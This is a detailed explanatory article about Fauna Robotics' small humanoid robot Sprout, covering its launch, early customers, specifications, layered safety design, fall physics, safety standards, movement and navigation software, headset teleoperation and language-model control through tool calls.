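After about two years of secret development, Fauna put Sprout on sale on 27 January 2026 as the Creator Edition, starting at $50,000. The price included grippers, a battery, and software for walking, navigation and teleoperation, according to Sacra. Fauna built the robots in New York City and delivered the first ones by hand. It also promised to handle data and provide support within the United States. That mattered to buyers who avoided Chinese robots because of tariffs or security concerns.

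In its launch statement, Fauna Robotics said developers could start building real applications "within minutes rather than months", and it included first-time developers among the intended users. But programmers had to work through ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source software for robots, and the examples were in Python and C++. Besides the voice-control example, Fauna supplied examples for running a custom walking policy and recording teleoperation sessions. A robotics student would have found this familiar, but a designer or schoolteacher would probably have needed help. Fauna planned to add more programming languages and an alternative to ROS later.

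Cochran believed that Fauna was "the first American company to be actively shipping robots as a developer platform". This could be true only of humanoids. The American company iRobot began selling a programmable version of the Roomba in 2007, and Boston Dynamics, also American, put its four-legged robot Spot on general sale with a software development kit in 2020.

Cochran used the errand to the office refrigerator to show a WIRED reporter how an application might work. A language model interpreted his request, and the robot walked over, looked inside and came back to report several sodas. Cochran compared this to "Hello World", the simple program that beginners traditionally write first. The task was also easy for a robot, because the refrigerator had a glass door and Sprout did not have to open it.

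### The first users

Fauna named Disney, Boston Dynamics, NYU and the University of California, San Diego, as early customers. Bloomberg called them research and development partners, so some may not have paid the full price. Fauna said the group was exploring uses in retail, entertainment, home services and other places where people gather, but did not give each customer's purpose.

NYU researchers were using Sprout to study new ways for robots to handle objects and interact with people, according to WIRED. NYU Tandon's *New York's Fauna Robotics Emerges from Stealth with Sprout* reports that the university's engineering school was among the first institutions to do research with the robot. Ludovic Righetti, a professor there, said a smaller, safer robot gave students "the confidence to learn with less physical risk". He also looked forward to seeing Sprout walk and handle objects at the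 same time, in the laboratory and among people.

Righetti's comment supports Fauna's argument about safety because it concerns what students are willing to try, as well as how hard the robot might hit them. But it appeared in Fauna's own launch statement, and much of it concerned future work. NYU was also Pinto's university, so its early interest is weaker evidence of demand than an order from a laboratory with no connection to the company would be.

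Boston Dynamics was a more surprising customer, since it makes a much larger and stronger humanoid, Atlas. Marc Theermann, its chief strategy officer, told the Associated Press that a buyer could take Sprout out of the box and "start walking it around immediately". He added that "if you squint", you could imagine people welcoming such a robot into their homes. His first comment is useful evidence that Sprout was easy to start using, because he works for another robot maker, but he was much more cautious about Sprout as a home robot.

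Disney already used robots at some of its theme parks, and its research division had built expressive robots. It may have wanted Sprout for similar work, but Fauna did not describe Disney's or the San Diego university's plans for the robot in its announcement.

Cochran expected entertainment and services to be the first real markets for humanoids, ahead of factories. He pointed out that services employ more than 80% of today's workforce, and that healthcare, education and elder care are short of staff. Fauna was already talking to hotels about a robot butler that would bring guests items such as toothbrushes. Wheeled robots have made such deliveries since 2014 without needing to balance on two legs, so a hotel would have to believe that guests would enjoy meeting Sprout enough to justify the extra cost.

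## Sprout's body and how it is made safe near people

Fauna wanted Sprout to work in shops, schools and hotels, where it could bump into people who had no training with robots. Fauna's argument for allowing this is mostly about Sprout's body. A small, light robot with soft covers can do less damage than a heavy metal one, even when its software fails.

### Specifications

Sprout is about as tall as a typical five-year-old and as heavy as a typical seven-year-old. It weighs just under 23 kg, the maximum that American workplace guidance recommends one person lift in ideal conditions, and an adult can move it by a handle on its back. The figures below come from *Fauna Sprout*, which the company released in January 2026.

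| Feature | Specification |
|---|---|
| Height, width and depth | 107 × 45 × 21 cm |
| Weight | 22.7 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 29, including two for the eyebrows |
| Camera | One stereo depth camera |
| Distance sensors | Four |
| Microphones | Four |
| Onboard computer | NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB |
| Battery | 46.8 V lithium-ion, 5 Ah (standard) or 10 Ah (extended) |
| Running time | 3 to 3.5 hours |
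| Conditions | Indoor use only, 10 to 30 °C |

The stereo camera measures depth by comparing the images from its two lenses. The distance sensors time how long a pulse of light takes to bounce back from an obstacle.

Fauna Robotics' product page, *Meet Sprout*, lists six joints in each arm, five in each leg and two in the neck. The grippers and eyebrows bring the count to 28 degrees of freedom, and the 29th is probably the waist, which bends forward. A leg needs six joints to place its foot at any position and angle. Using five saves one motor per leg but restricts where and how Sprout can step.

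Fauna's engineers don't specify which battery the running time of 3 to 3.5 hours applies to, but heise online ties it to the larger one. That reading fits the power figures, because the larger battery holds 468 watt-hours (46.8 V × 10 Ah), enough for an average draw of about 134 to 156 watts over that time. The standard battery holds half as much, so Sprout would have to average only 67 to 78 watts, and its main computer alone can draw 60. Sprout therefore probably runs for a little over an hour and a half on the standard battery before it needs a swap.

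### What Sprout can lift and hold

Fauna gives three limits for each arm position, depending on how long the robot holds the load. All are in kilograms for one arm.

| Arm position | Under 10 seconds | Under 90 seconds | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised forward | 3.7 | 1.75 | 0.7 |
| Raised to the side | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Elbow bent | 11.2 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The limits fall with time because a motor holding up a weight draws current and heats up, even when the motor isn't turning. Sprout beeps and pulses orange lights when its motors get too hot.

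The arm's position matters because of leverage. Sprout's arms are 48 cm long, so 0.7 kg at the end of an outstretched arm puts a turning force of 0.7 × 9.81 × 0.48 ≈ 3.3 newton-metres on the shoulder, in addition to the turning force from the arm's own weight. A 3.7 kg load adds about 17 newton-metres. Bending the elbow reduces the strain on the shoulder by bringing the load closer to the body.

These are theoretical maximums, and Fauna warns that the real limits may differ when a person is operating the robot. The 11.2 kg figure applies for less than ten seconds in one position.

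The gripper often limits how much Sprout can lift more than the arm does. Software caps its squeeze at 12 newtons (N), about the weight of a 1.2 kg object, while an adult can pinch with 50 N or more. Friction on both sides of an object keeps it from slipping. If the friction on each side can reach 0.7 times the squeezing force, which is plausible for the gripper's rubber lining on dry cardboard, Sprout can hold 2 × 0.7 × 12 ≈ 17 N, or 1.7 kg. On a wet, smooth surface, where the ratio might be 0.3, the limit drops to about 0.7 kg.

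Sprout should therefore be able to hold a television remote, a paperback, a soft toy or a half-litre bottle of water for as long as its battery lasts. A full mug is close to the limit with the arm outstretched. A litre carton of milk weighs just over a kilogram. If the carton was dry, Sprout could hold it out for up to 90 seconds, or close to its body for longer. A two-litre bottle would probably slip. Sprout could carry a heavier bag for a short time if the handles hooked over the gripper, but it could not carry a full saucepan.

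Fauna says that hands with several fingers might be useful later. For now, it expects fetching, handing over objects and physical play to depend more on reliable movement than on finger dexterity.

Robotics history mostly supports Fauna's choice of simple grippers. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that nobody has made jointed fingers sturdy, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work. Simple grippers with two parallel fingers, which date from the 1960s, are still the most common robot hands.

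Sprout has no cameras on its wrists. Fauna left them out to keep the robot simpler and considers the head camera sufficient for a broad range of research. But a gripper can hide the object it is reaching for, especially inside a bag or behind a cereal box, and the specifications list no touch sensors that could make up for the missing view. An operator can lean the robot to one side to see better, but an autonomous program would have to learn to do the same.

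### Three layers of protection

Fauna's engineers arranged Sprout's safety features in three layers, so that the others can still limit the harm if one fails.

The mechanical and electrical layer includes the low weight, soft covers and shielding from hot or live parts. The engineers chose each joint's motor individually, avoiding oversized ones, which would have added weight and heat. The motors are also backdrivable, meaning a person can turn a joint by pushing on the limb.

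Sprout has soft covers over a body of aluminium and composite materials. The covers reduce the force of a collision by making it last longer. The average force of an impact is the energy absorbed divided by the stopping distance. If 10 joules of energy are absorbed over 5 mm, the average force is 2,000 newtons. If padding increases the stopping distance to 20 mm, the average force falls to 500 newtons. Fauna does not give the covers' thickness, so these figures only illustrate the principle.

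This layer still works if the battery fails or every computer on the robot crashes. It can soften a collision but cannot prevent one, and it does not remove every mechanical hazard. Cochran wrote at the launch that Sprout had "no pinch points", places where moving parts can trap a finger, but his engineers claimed only to have minimised them. Their version is more believable, since a gripper can trap a finger.

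The second layer is a safety system that runs on small embedded processors, separate from the main computer that runs customers' programs. It monitors the robot, reads the distance sensors and enforces limits even when a program on the main computer has failed. It is meant to catch errors such as a student's code freezing while Sprout is walking towards a wall, or commanding a movement outside the permitted range. It cannot react to an obstacle that its sensors miss.

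Sprout is also harder to stop than a wheeled robot, which can usually cut its power and stay where it is, because a two-legged robot may fall over. Fauna says Sprout has an emergency stop but doesn't describe what the robot does after someone uses it. If Sprout went limp at once, the 22.7 kg robot could fall on whoever pressed the button, but sitting down first would take time.

The third layer is in the software that controls movement, and includes vision-based navigation around obstacles and the compliant policies. If a child grabs Sprout's arm, the arm should move with the child's hand. Neither of the other layers would necessarily treat a grabbed arm as a fault.

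Customers can unintentionally weaken this layer. Sprout's SDK lets them replace the walking policy with their own, and a researcher who rewards a new policy only for speed may produce a robot that resists being pushed. The soft covers and embedded limits would remain, but people used to Sprout's gentle reactions might not expect it to resist.

An intruder who took over the robot's software could do more harm. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer concerned cybersecurity. Fauna's account likewise describes the physical protections in detail but has no comparable discussion of keeping intruders out, even though people can steer the robot over a network.

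### Why a small robot falls more gently

A standing robot has stored energy that a fall releases. The amount is its mass, times the strength of gravity, times the distance its centre of mass drops. If Sprout's centre of mass is at half its height, a fall to the floor releases about

22.7 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.535 m ≈ 119 J.

That is the energy of a 12 kg suitcase dropped from one metre. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because a fallen robot's centre of mass is still several centimetres above the floor. Fauna Robotics also describes Sprout's centre of gravity as low.

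The energy released in a fall rises steeply with the robot's size. If every dimension grows by a factor of *s*, the volume and therefore the mass grow by a factor of *s*³. The centre of mass starts *s* times higher, so the energy grows by a factor of *s*⁴. A Sprout enlarged to 1.70 m would be 1.59 times as tall, weigh about 91 kg and release about 760 J, more than six times as much as the original.

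Most of the difference comes from weight rather than speed. If a rigid pole as tall as Sprout toppled from rest, its top would hit the floor at about 5.6 metres per second. The top of a 1.70 m pole would hit at 7.1 metres per second, about a quarter faster.

A real full-size humanoid can be much lighter than an enlarged Sprout, however. 1X lists its home humanoid, NEO, at 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) and 66 pounds (29.9 kg), about a third of what a Sprout of that height would weigh. By the same calculation, NEO releases about 246 J in a fall, which is twice Sprout's figure but far below the 760 J for an enlarged Sprout.

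According to The Robot Report, NEO's motors move its joints by pulling on tendons, and it has a soft polymer body from head to toe. A company can therefore get much of the benefit of low weight without making a robot the size of a small child. This weakens the case for making Sprout so short, though Sprout is still safer if it falls.

Falls are only one source of danger. At its listed top running speed of 6.2 metres per second, NEO would have about 575 J of energy from its forward motion alone, more than twice what it would release by falling over. Limiting speed can therefore matter as much as limiting weight.

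The harm from a fall also depends on whom Sprout hits. If it topples against a standing adult, it will probably hit the legs or hips. Although Sprout is small for a humanoid, a toddler it might meet in a nursery school is shorter and weighs about half as much, so the same fall could strike the child's head.

Fauna admits that Sprout's height limits it in some places. If its shoulders are about 80 cm from the floor, a guess based on its proportions, its grippers can reach up to about 130 cm. That is high enough for a dining table and the front of a kitchen worktop, but wall cupboards in American kitchens usually start slightly higher. Fauna accepted the shorter reach so that falls and accidental contact would involve less energy.

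### Brooks's warning about walking robots

Fauna's engineers cite an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks to support their claim that a small robot is safer. Brooks co-founded iRobot and later started Rethink Robotics, which sold humanoids to factories. Most of the essay is about hands, but a shorter part is about walking, and its argument covers more than the energy of a simple fall.

People walk partly by storing energy in springy tendons and reusing it on the next step. According to Brooks, current humanoids stay upright with powerful motors that add energy whenever the robot begins to tip. If the correction works, the legs push against the ground and remove the extra energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the robot falls with its legs already moving fast, and they can hit anyone nearby very hard.

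Brooks calculates that a robot twice the size needs eight times the energy to move at the same speed, because its mass grows with the cube of its length. The fourth-power rule applies to falls, where the body also has further to drop. Brooks adds that eight could be too low. A leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only with the square of its length, so a larger robot may need proportionally thicker and heavier legs.

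Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. When a reader asked why a falling robot couldn't just cut its motors, he replied that the limbs would still be moving, "like an axe falling on you". The same problem limits what Sprout's embedded safety system can do once a fall has begun.

The essay supports Fauna's view that smaller humanoids are safer. Brooks has walked within centimetres of half-size humanoids and felt quite safe, but he calls them only "safe-ish" and offers no measurements. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about legs. That interest doesn't change the physics, but his claim that walking robots must be very stiff is less certain, since Fauna trained Sprout to yield. NEO's low weight also shows that mass need not rise as steeply with size as it does in his example.

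Brooks also argues that humanoids make sense only if they are full-size, because their purpose is to do human tasks in spaces built for humans. Sprout's small size avoids much of the danger he describes, but it also means giving up some of those tasks. That trade-off is reasonable for a robot that plays with children and fetches light objects, but much less so for one that is supposed to put the dishes away.

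### The missing measurements

Fauna's paper explains why Sprout's design should reduce harm and includes a photograph of a child's hand squeezing the robot. It reports no measured impact forces, fall tests or injury data. The explanation is sound, but it doesn't establish how hard Sprout hits when it falls or how often it falls during a normal day.

Sprout's stated grip limit is 12 N. A technical specification for robots that work beside factory staff allows a steady force of up to 140 N on an adult's hand or fingers, more than ten times as much, so Sprout's limit leaves a wide margin even for a child's smaller hand. But the limit depends on software, and Fauna does not say how much force the motor could produce if the limit failed.

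1X has published at least one injury figure for NEO, a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. Engineers use the HIC in car crash tests. They take the average acceleration of a dummy's head over a short interval, in multiples of gravity, raise it to the power of 2.5 and multiply the result by the length of the interval in seconds. The HIC is the highest value from any interval. An average of 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds gives about 250. American crash rules allow up to 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a dummy of a one-year-old.

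A HIC below 250 would be reassuring if it covered the worst realistic accident. The result depends on which part of the robot hits the head, how fast that part is moving and whether the head is free to move away. A gentle bump from an arm and a fall onto a child lying on the floor would give very different numbers. Even so, outsiders can test a published figure, and Fauna offered nothing similar for Sprout.

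In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit thinks a polished demonstration reveals nothing about the rare, confusing situations that decide whether a robot is safe. Cass thinks makers should show how their robots learn from each failure. That advice suits his company's business, but his point about demonstrations applies to Sprout's collision with the table wheel. The visiting reporter learned something from that one stumble in an office that the specifications did not show, though a systematic test would need many more such incidents.

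Fauna's safety claims varied with the audience. Its launch statement called its robots "safe to be around" for adults, children and pets. Its product page advertises "safer human interaction", and its engineers wrote of operation "with less risk". The published evidence supports the two more cautious claims but not the launch statement.

### Safety standards and certification

ISO 13482 is the existing standard closest to Sprout's intended use. The 2014 edition was the first to set safety requirements for personal care robots, according to BSI, the British standards body. It requires a maker to identify its robot's hazards, from battery faults to unwanted contact, and estimate the risk of each. The maker must then design out each hazard where possible, add protective measures where it can't, and warn users about any remaining risk. The standard also covers the reliability of safety-related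 controls.

A new edition will extend the standard to service robots for both personal and commercial use. ISO says its requirements are based on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. The Slovenian standards body published an earlier draft in November 2024 (SIST, 2024). The final draft was awaiting approval in mid-2026, and the finished standard had still not been published that September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

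Balance is a separate difficulty because most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active control, according to a report on humanoids by IEEE (2025), the international engineering association. A separate draft ISO standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that, like Sprout, need active control to stay upright and could become unstable if they lost power. But it applies only to industrial workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and it specifically excludes household robots.

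Neither standard therefore fully covers Sprout, since the one for homes was not written mainly for balancing robots and ISO 25785-1, which is for balancing robots, does not cover homes. Work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so it is unlikely to be finished before mid-2028. Novanta supplies parts to robot makers and belongs to the group drafting the standard. A maker of home humanoids could use its balance tests once they exist, but would still have to adapt them for children, pets and cluttered floors.

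The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique notes that the relevant standards depend on how a robot is actually used, not on how it looks. The same humanoid might need one assessment for a factory and another for a hotel lobby.

Fauna names no safety certification for Sprout in its paper, launch statement or product page. This is partly because no standard for balancing robots was finished, but the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 was already available. Certification to that standard is generally voluntary in the United States, and a start-up selling a few robots to laboratories may have decided to wait. Without certification, a university or school that wants to let children play with Sprout has to assess the risks itself, without any published impact tests.

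## How Sprout moves, finds its way and talks

Soft covers limit the harm when Sprout bumps into somebody, but how often that happens depends mostly on its software. Fauna divided the software into separate services for movement, mapping, expression and speech, which customers can replace individually. The balance and safety services have reserved processor time, so a customer's badly written program should not make the robot stumble. Most public information about Sprout's design comes from *Fauna Sprout*, which explains it in detail but reports very few measurements.

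### Modes of movement

Sprout has separate modes for walking, kneeling, crawling, sitting and dancing. A program called a state machine keeps track of the current mode and permits only certain changes. Each mode has its own limits, such as how far the body may lean or a joint may bend. A navigation program, a language model or a person with a headset can request a change of mode, and the same safety checks apply to every request.

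One or more policies carry out each mode. A policy sets targets, such as an angle for each joint, and a simpler controller works out how hard the motor should turn. The standard formula for this kind of controller is

torque = *k*ₚ × (target angle − actual angle) − *k*_d × joint speed

The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that reduces overshooting. If a knee is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target and the spring constant *k*ₚ is 50 newton-metres per radian, the spring term is 5 newton-metres. These figures are illustrative, since Fauna's paper does not give its own. Limits on current and power then cap the result, so the motor cannot exceed them even if the policy produces an absurd target.

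Changing modes is a common cause of falls. A kneeling policy is trained with a knee on the floor, so if it took over while Sprout was in mid-stride, it would start from a posture not covered in its training. Fauna therefore trained separate policies for the movements between postures, each ending in a posture from which the next mode can take over.

The engineers started the practice runs from many random variations on the ideal posture, because a real robot is never in exactly the right position. Changes of mode also have their own safety limits. If Sprout gets into an unsafe position while kneeling down, for example, the software can abandon the movement.

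### The case for a single network

Some robotics companies are trying to remove most of these divisions. In an end-to-end system, one neural network takes in the camera images and the instruction and controls the robot's joints. Fauna's engineers accept that such systems can perform very well, but they chose separate modes so they could define where each policy is safe to use, test it alone, and improve crawling without any risk of making walking worse.

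The main argument for a single network is that the parts of a divided system exchange only the information its designers thought to include. Sprout's walking policy receives a speed and a body height but no camera images, so it cannot shorten a step to avoid a toy in front of the robot's foot. The navigation software can steer the robot around the toy, but it does not place the feet. A single network could learn the connection between the image of the toy and the movement of the foot without an engineer having to define it.

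A single neural network may also learn a task better by practising others. A researcher at Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI for robots, argued this in OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025). She expected general systems to be more successful than systems that do one thing very well. Her company's neural network could fold laundry, scoop coffee beans and assemble a cardboard box. But it was too large to run on the robot, so a workstation in the same apartment computed the movements and sent them over a data connection. If such a connection drops, a robot arm on a stable base can stop and wait, but Sprout still has to keep its balance.

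As a compromise, several humanoid makers use a large model to interpret language and images and send commands to separate policies that control the body. Fauna's engineers cite two examples, Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1. Sprout's software suits this arrangement because a customer can run a large model on a workstation while policies on the robot keep it upright.

Fauna's choice of separate modes is sensible for a robot that may have a child standing next to it. But Fauna bases the choice on an argument about testing, not on evidence that such a robot falls less often. It has not published a comparison with an end-to-end policy on Sprout.

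### Training Sprout to yield

To make Sprout compliant, training rewards it for staying stable when pushed and for resisting the push as little as possible. These aims partly conflict, because the robot needs some resistance to stay upright when somebody leans on it, but constant resistance would make it unpleasant to bump into. Training therefore favours policies that push back only as much as balance requires.

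Suppose a child pulls Sprout's outstretched arm 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) away from its target, and the spring constant is 20 newton-metres per radian. If the policy leaves the target where it was, the spring formula gives a torque of 6 newton-metres, or about 12.5 newtons of force at the end of a 48 cm arm. If the policy moves the target to within 0.1 radians of the arm's new position, the force drops to about 4 newtons, roughly the weight of a 400-gram object.

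Compliance also allows new uses, such as leading the robot by the hand. However, Fauna applied the training to every mode but only to "certain transitions", which it did not specify. Sprout may therefore be stiffer at some moments while getting up or kneeling down, when a child might well reach out to help it.

### Making the simulator more realistic

A policy learns to use whatever the simulator allows, including movements that a real motor could not make. In the simplest model of an electric motor, the greatest available torque falls steadily as the motor speeds up:

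maximum torque = stall torque × (1 − speed ÷ no-load speed)

Stall torque is what a motor can produce when it is not turning, and no-load speed is how fast it spins with nothing attached. Available torque falls linearly between the two, so a motor with a stall torque of 20 newton-metres can produce only 5 at three-quarters of its no-load speed. This matters most when a robot stumbles, because it has to swing a leg quickly and then push hard. A robot trained in a simulator that allowed the full 20 newton-metres at any speed would learn recoveries that fail in the real world.

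Fauna's motor models include this effect, as well as delays and power limits. A motor delay of only 20 milliseconds puts a foot moving at 1 metre per second 2 cm from where the policy expected it to be. The engineers began with the manufacturers' specifications, measured the motors on a dynamometer (a device that measures torque and speed), then adjusted the models to fit data from real robots.

A simulation also needs the right starting angles. Fauna sets each motor's zero position on a precise calibration table. An error of 2 degrees at the hip would move the foot of a half-metre leg by nearly 2 cm. Fauna supplies the zeroing specifications, so customers can repeat the procedure.

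heise online noted that Fauna did not disclose which motors it uses. Fauna says customers get the assumptions behind its motor models in the documentation, however, and a laboratory needs those more than a brand name if it wants to train a walking policy of its own.

The finished policies worked well enough for a demonstration in January 2026. Sprout walked slowly but steadily on uneven ground and danced the Twist and the Floss, according to the Associated Press report in The Star.

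### Steering Sprout with a headset

Fauna's teleoperation app, Embody, runs on Meta's Quest consumer headsets. It sends the robot the positions of points on the operator's body, and the robot sends back live video and signals that make the hand controllers vibrate. Embody also measures the operator's arms and torso and asks how far they can comfortably squat.

The software then treats the arms and the rest of the body differently. For the arms, it takes the position of each wrist relative to the operator's pelvis and scales it to Sprout's size. It then finds joint angles that would put the gripper in that position, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. Several sets of angles may be possible, so the program gives each one separate penalties for missing the desired position, missing the desired orientation, and putting the arm in an awkward posture. A completely straight arm is awkward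 because a small movement of the hand could require a large, sudden movement of the elbow.

The operator's head height sets Sprout's body height by simple proportion. If the operator's head is 170 cm from the floor when standing and 110 cm in a comfortable squat, then 140 cm is halfway, and Sprout lowers its body to the middle of its own range. The walking policy finds a stable way to reach that height without copying the operator's legs. Copying them would probably tip Sprout over.

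To control leaning, the policy uses the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body. When Sprout is upright, gravity points straight down through its torso, which the software could write as 0 forwards and 1 downwards. If Sprout leans forwards by 30 degrees, the figures become 0.5 and 0.87. A sloping floor doesn't change these figures, and neither does turning to face another way, so the policy can hold a given lean without tracking the robot's compass direction.

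With full-body control, an operator can reach keys or a sheet of paper on the floor. Embody also has a seated mode, and the operator can use Sprout's arms while the robot kneels or sits.

Squatting for an hour to collect data is tiring, though, and other designers have avoided it. *YOR* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that stands on a wheeled base and raises or lowers itself on a lift. Its operators use the same Quest controllers but change the robot's height with buttons. The designers wanted to spare people uncomfortable squats and to separate height from arm movement. Operators have used the system to load a dishwasher, water plants and lift a basket from the ground. Fauna's method is probably easier to learn, since people already know how to bend down, but buttons may be better for a long day of recording.

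### Turning corrections into training data

When Embody records a session as training material, it saves three streams of data at different rates.

| What it records | Times per second | Records in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of colour images from the stereo camera | 30 | 18,000 |
| Commands to the robot, such as gripper positions and walking speed | 50 | 30,000 |
| The state of the robot's body | 125 | 75,000 |

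The body needs the fastest rate because a joint can move a long way between two camera frames. The operator presses a button to mark the useful parts of a session, so a developer can leave out the minute when the operator was adjusting the headset. The images also capture the room and anyone in it.

The simplest way to use such recordings is to train a policy to do what the operator did in each situation. This often works at first and then fails as errors build up. Suppose a policy has learned from 200 good demonstrations how to pick up a cup. If the gripper drifts 2 cm to the left, the camera image no longer resembles any of the demonstrations, because the operators never drifted that far. The policy's next movement is then more likely to be wrong too.

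Fauna's remedy follows a method called DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. They showed that with plain copying, a task ten times as long can in the worst case produce a hundred times as many errors. If an expert also supplies the right action in situations the policy itself gets into, and mistakes are recoverable, errors grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

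On Sprout, the operator wears the headset, watches the policy work and pauses it when it starts to fail. The operator's hands are probably far from the position of the robot's grippers, so the arms would jump if the operator took control immediately. Embody therefore displays a "ghost" of the controllers where the grippers stopped. The operator lines up the real controllers with the ghost and continues from there. The system saves the correction, and the developer adds it to the original demonstrations and retrains the policy.

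This method uses an operator's time well because each correction covers a situation that the policy could not handle. However, Fauna's paper does not describe a manipulation skill that Sprout learned this way, or estimate how many corrections such a skill would take.

### Working out where the robot is

Sprout must track its position to walk to another room. This is harder for Sprout than for a wheeled robot, which can count the turns of its wheels, because Sprout's feet slip and land unevenly and each step shakes the camera in its head. Its software therefore combines data from the stereo camera, a motion sensor, a speed estimate from the walking software, and corrections from places it has already mapped. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, updates the combined estimate 50 times a second.

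The filter gives more weight to the more reliable source. If the estimate from the legs is that Sprout has moved 1.00 m, give or take 4 cm, and the estimate from the camera is 1.10 m, give or take 2 cm, the camera gets four times the weight, because weight is inversely proportional to the square of the uncertainty. The combined estimate is 1.08 m, give or take about 1.8 cm, which is more precise than either estimate alone. If the camera faces a blank wall, its uncertainty rises and the filter gives the other sources more weight.

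Small errors still accumulate. A 1% error over a 20-metre walk is 20 cm. Sprout is 45 cm wide, so it has only 17.5 cm to spare on each side of an 80 cm doorway.

The mapping software limits the damage by building many small maps instead of one large one. Each map is a three-dimensional grid whose cells store the distance to the nearest surface, positive on one side and negative on the other, so the surface lies where the sign changes. Combining many camera readings reduces their errors. For example, if three readings put a cell 1, 2 and 3 cm in front of a wall, an equally weighted average puts it at 2 cm.

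Sprout starts a new small map when it leaves the area of the current one or when its estimated position suddenly jumps. Each small map is rigid, so later corrections can move or turn it but not bend it. A brief error in the estimated position therefore spoils only a small part of the overall map.

When Sprout returns to a place it has visited, neural networks match details in the new camera image with those in earlier ones. The software uses a match to calculate how far Sprout's estimate of its position has drifted. For example, if Sprout walks around a block of offices and its estimate is 40 cm off when it gets back to the start, the software shifts all the small maps slightly. This spreads the error around the loop so that the two ends meet.

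The only comparison with other software in Fauna's paper comes from internal tests, in which the company's mapping program outperformed RTAB-Map, a well-known open-source alternative, while using about 30% as much computing power. Fauna's program typically uses a third of one of the twelve processor cores in Sprout's main computer. The saving is plausible because Fauna designed its program for a single robot, while RTAB-Map has to support many kinds of robots and sensors.

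The claim of better performance is harder to assess because Fauna did not publish the size of either program's errors, the buildings it used, the number of runs or its settings for RTAB-Map, which can affect the results considerably. It also did not report how often Sprout reaches its destination, which would matter more to most customers than the quality of the map.

### Planning a route

Sprout's software navigates with a grid that marks each part of the floor as free or blocked. One layer of the grid comes from the stored map, so somebody has to take Sprout around the building first. The other comes from live camera data and includes things that have moved since, such as chairs and people.

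A global planner finds a route from Sprout's position to its destination using Hybrid A*, a method that researchers developed for self-driving cars. For each partial route, it adds the distance covered to an estimate of the distance left, then extends the route with the lowest total. If one route has covered 3 metres with an estimated 6 to go, and another has covered 4 with an estimated 4 to go, it continues with the second because 8 is less than 9. It also considers the direction the robot is facing, so the path has no turns that the robot could not follow.

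A local planner handles the next stretch of the route and by default recalculates it ten times a second. At half a metre per second, Sprout would move only 5 cm between updates. If a person steps into the corridor, the local path bends around them while the overall route stays the same. The global planner searches for a new route only if Sprout has strayed far from the current one or a change in the map has blocked it.

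The last stage of the navigation software picks a point a short distance ahead on the local path and calculates a walking speed and turning rate to head toward it. It sends these to the walking policy, which accepts the same commands from a human operator. A laboratory can therefore start with a person steering and later switch to a program without retraining the walking policy.

### Lights and eyebrows

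Sprout's lights, sounds, eyebrows, head and arms show people what it is doing. For example, the lights on its face spin while a language model processes a request. The state machine that controls the legs allows only one state at a time, such as walking or kneeling. Fauna uses a different method for the expressive signals because Sprout can look curious and show that it is listening at the same time.

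Many small programs each generate settings for one or more channels, such as a colour for the lights or an angle for the eyebrows. The software combines these settings using a separate rule for each channel. Two light effects can add together to make the face brighter, while a new sound may replace the previous one. Developers can add their own expressions as animations or as recordings of a teleoperated performance.

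Safety alerts override all of this. If a motor overheats while Sprout is greeting a visitor, warning lights and beeping replace the greeting's lights and sounds. The same applies to serious faults, imminent loss of power and a likely collision. Other expressions can continue on channels the alert does not need, if that is safe.

Alerts need this priority because a robot that kept smiling during a fault would mislead people. But an alert helps only if people understand it, and a visitor to a shop may not know that pulsing orange lights mean hot motors. Fauna says its signals improve trust and engagement, though its paper reports no study of how people interpreted them.

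### From a spoken request to a walk

Fauna connected language models to Sprout through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 for giving models access to outside tools. Here, a tool is an action the model can request by name, such as setting a destination. Suppose a customer has built an agent from Fauna's parts, Sprout is sitting on a chair, and somebody says "Hey robot, go to the kitchen".

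1. A small program that listens all the time detects "hey robot" and starts the speech recogniser.
2. The speech recogniser turns the rest of the sentence into text. Fauna's closest integration is with a service from the company Deepgram, but customers can use NVIDIA's Riva software if they want to process speech locally.
3. The language model receives the text and a list of the available tools.
4. The model calls the tool for changing modes and requests walking. The state machine checks the request and runs the movement that gets Sprout out of the chair.
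5. The model calls the navigation tool with the kitchen's position on the map.
6. The planners find a route and send speeds and turning rates to the walking policy, which moves the legs.
7. When Sprout arrives or gets stuck, the model receives the result and writes a reply, which a synthetic voice reads out.

After each action, the model can check the result and choose another action, so it may repeat this loop several times. The customer's agent also needs to link the word "kitchen" to a point on the map. One option is to lead Sprout to the kitchen, get the robot's current position from the software and save it under the room's name.

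The model never controls the motors directly, which limits the effects of a misunderstanding. Google researchers used the same principle in 2022, when they had a language model called PaLM turn spoken requests into a sequence of set actions such as "open drawer". Brown University (2022) noted that the limited set of tasks helped stop the model's misunderstandings from causing erratic behaviour. A model can still choose the wrong action from a safe list and, for example, send Sprout to the wrong room.

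Unlike Sprout, Google's robot could pick things up on its own. People had demonstrated its actions by remote control. Sprout came with ready-made gestures, including nods, high-fives and handshakes, but Fauna supplied no autonomous manipulation at launch. If asked for a drink from the kitchen, Sprout could have walked there but couldn't have picked up the drink by itself.

### What customers had to build

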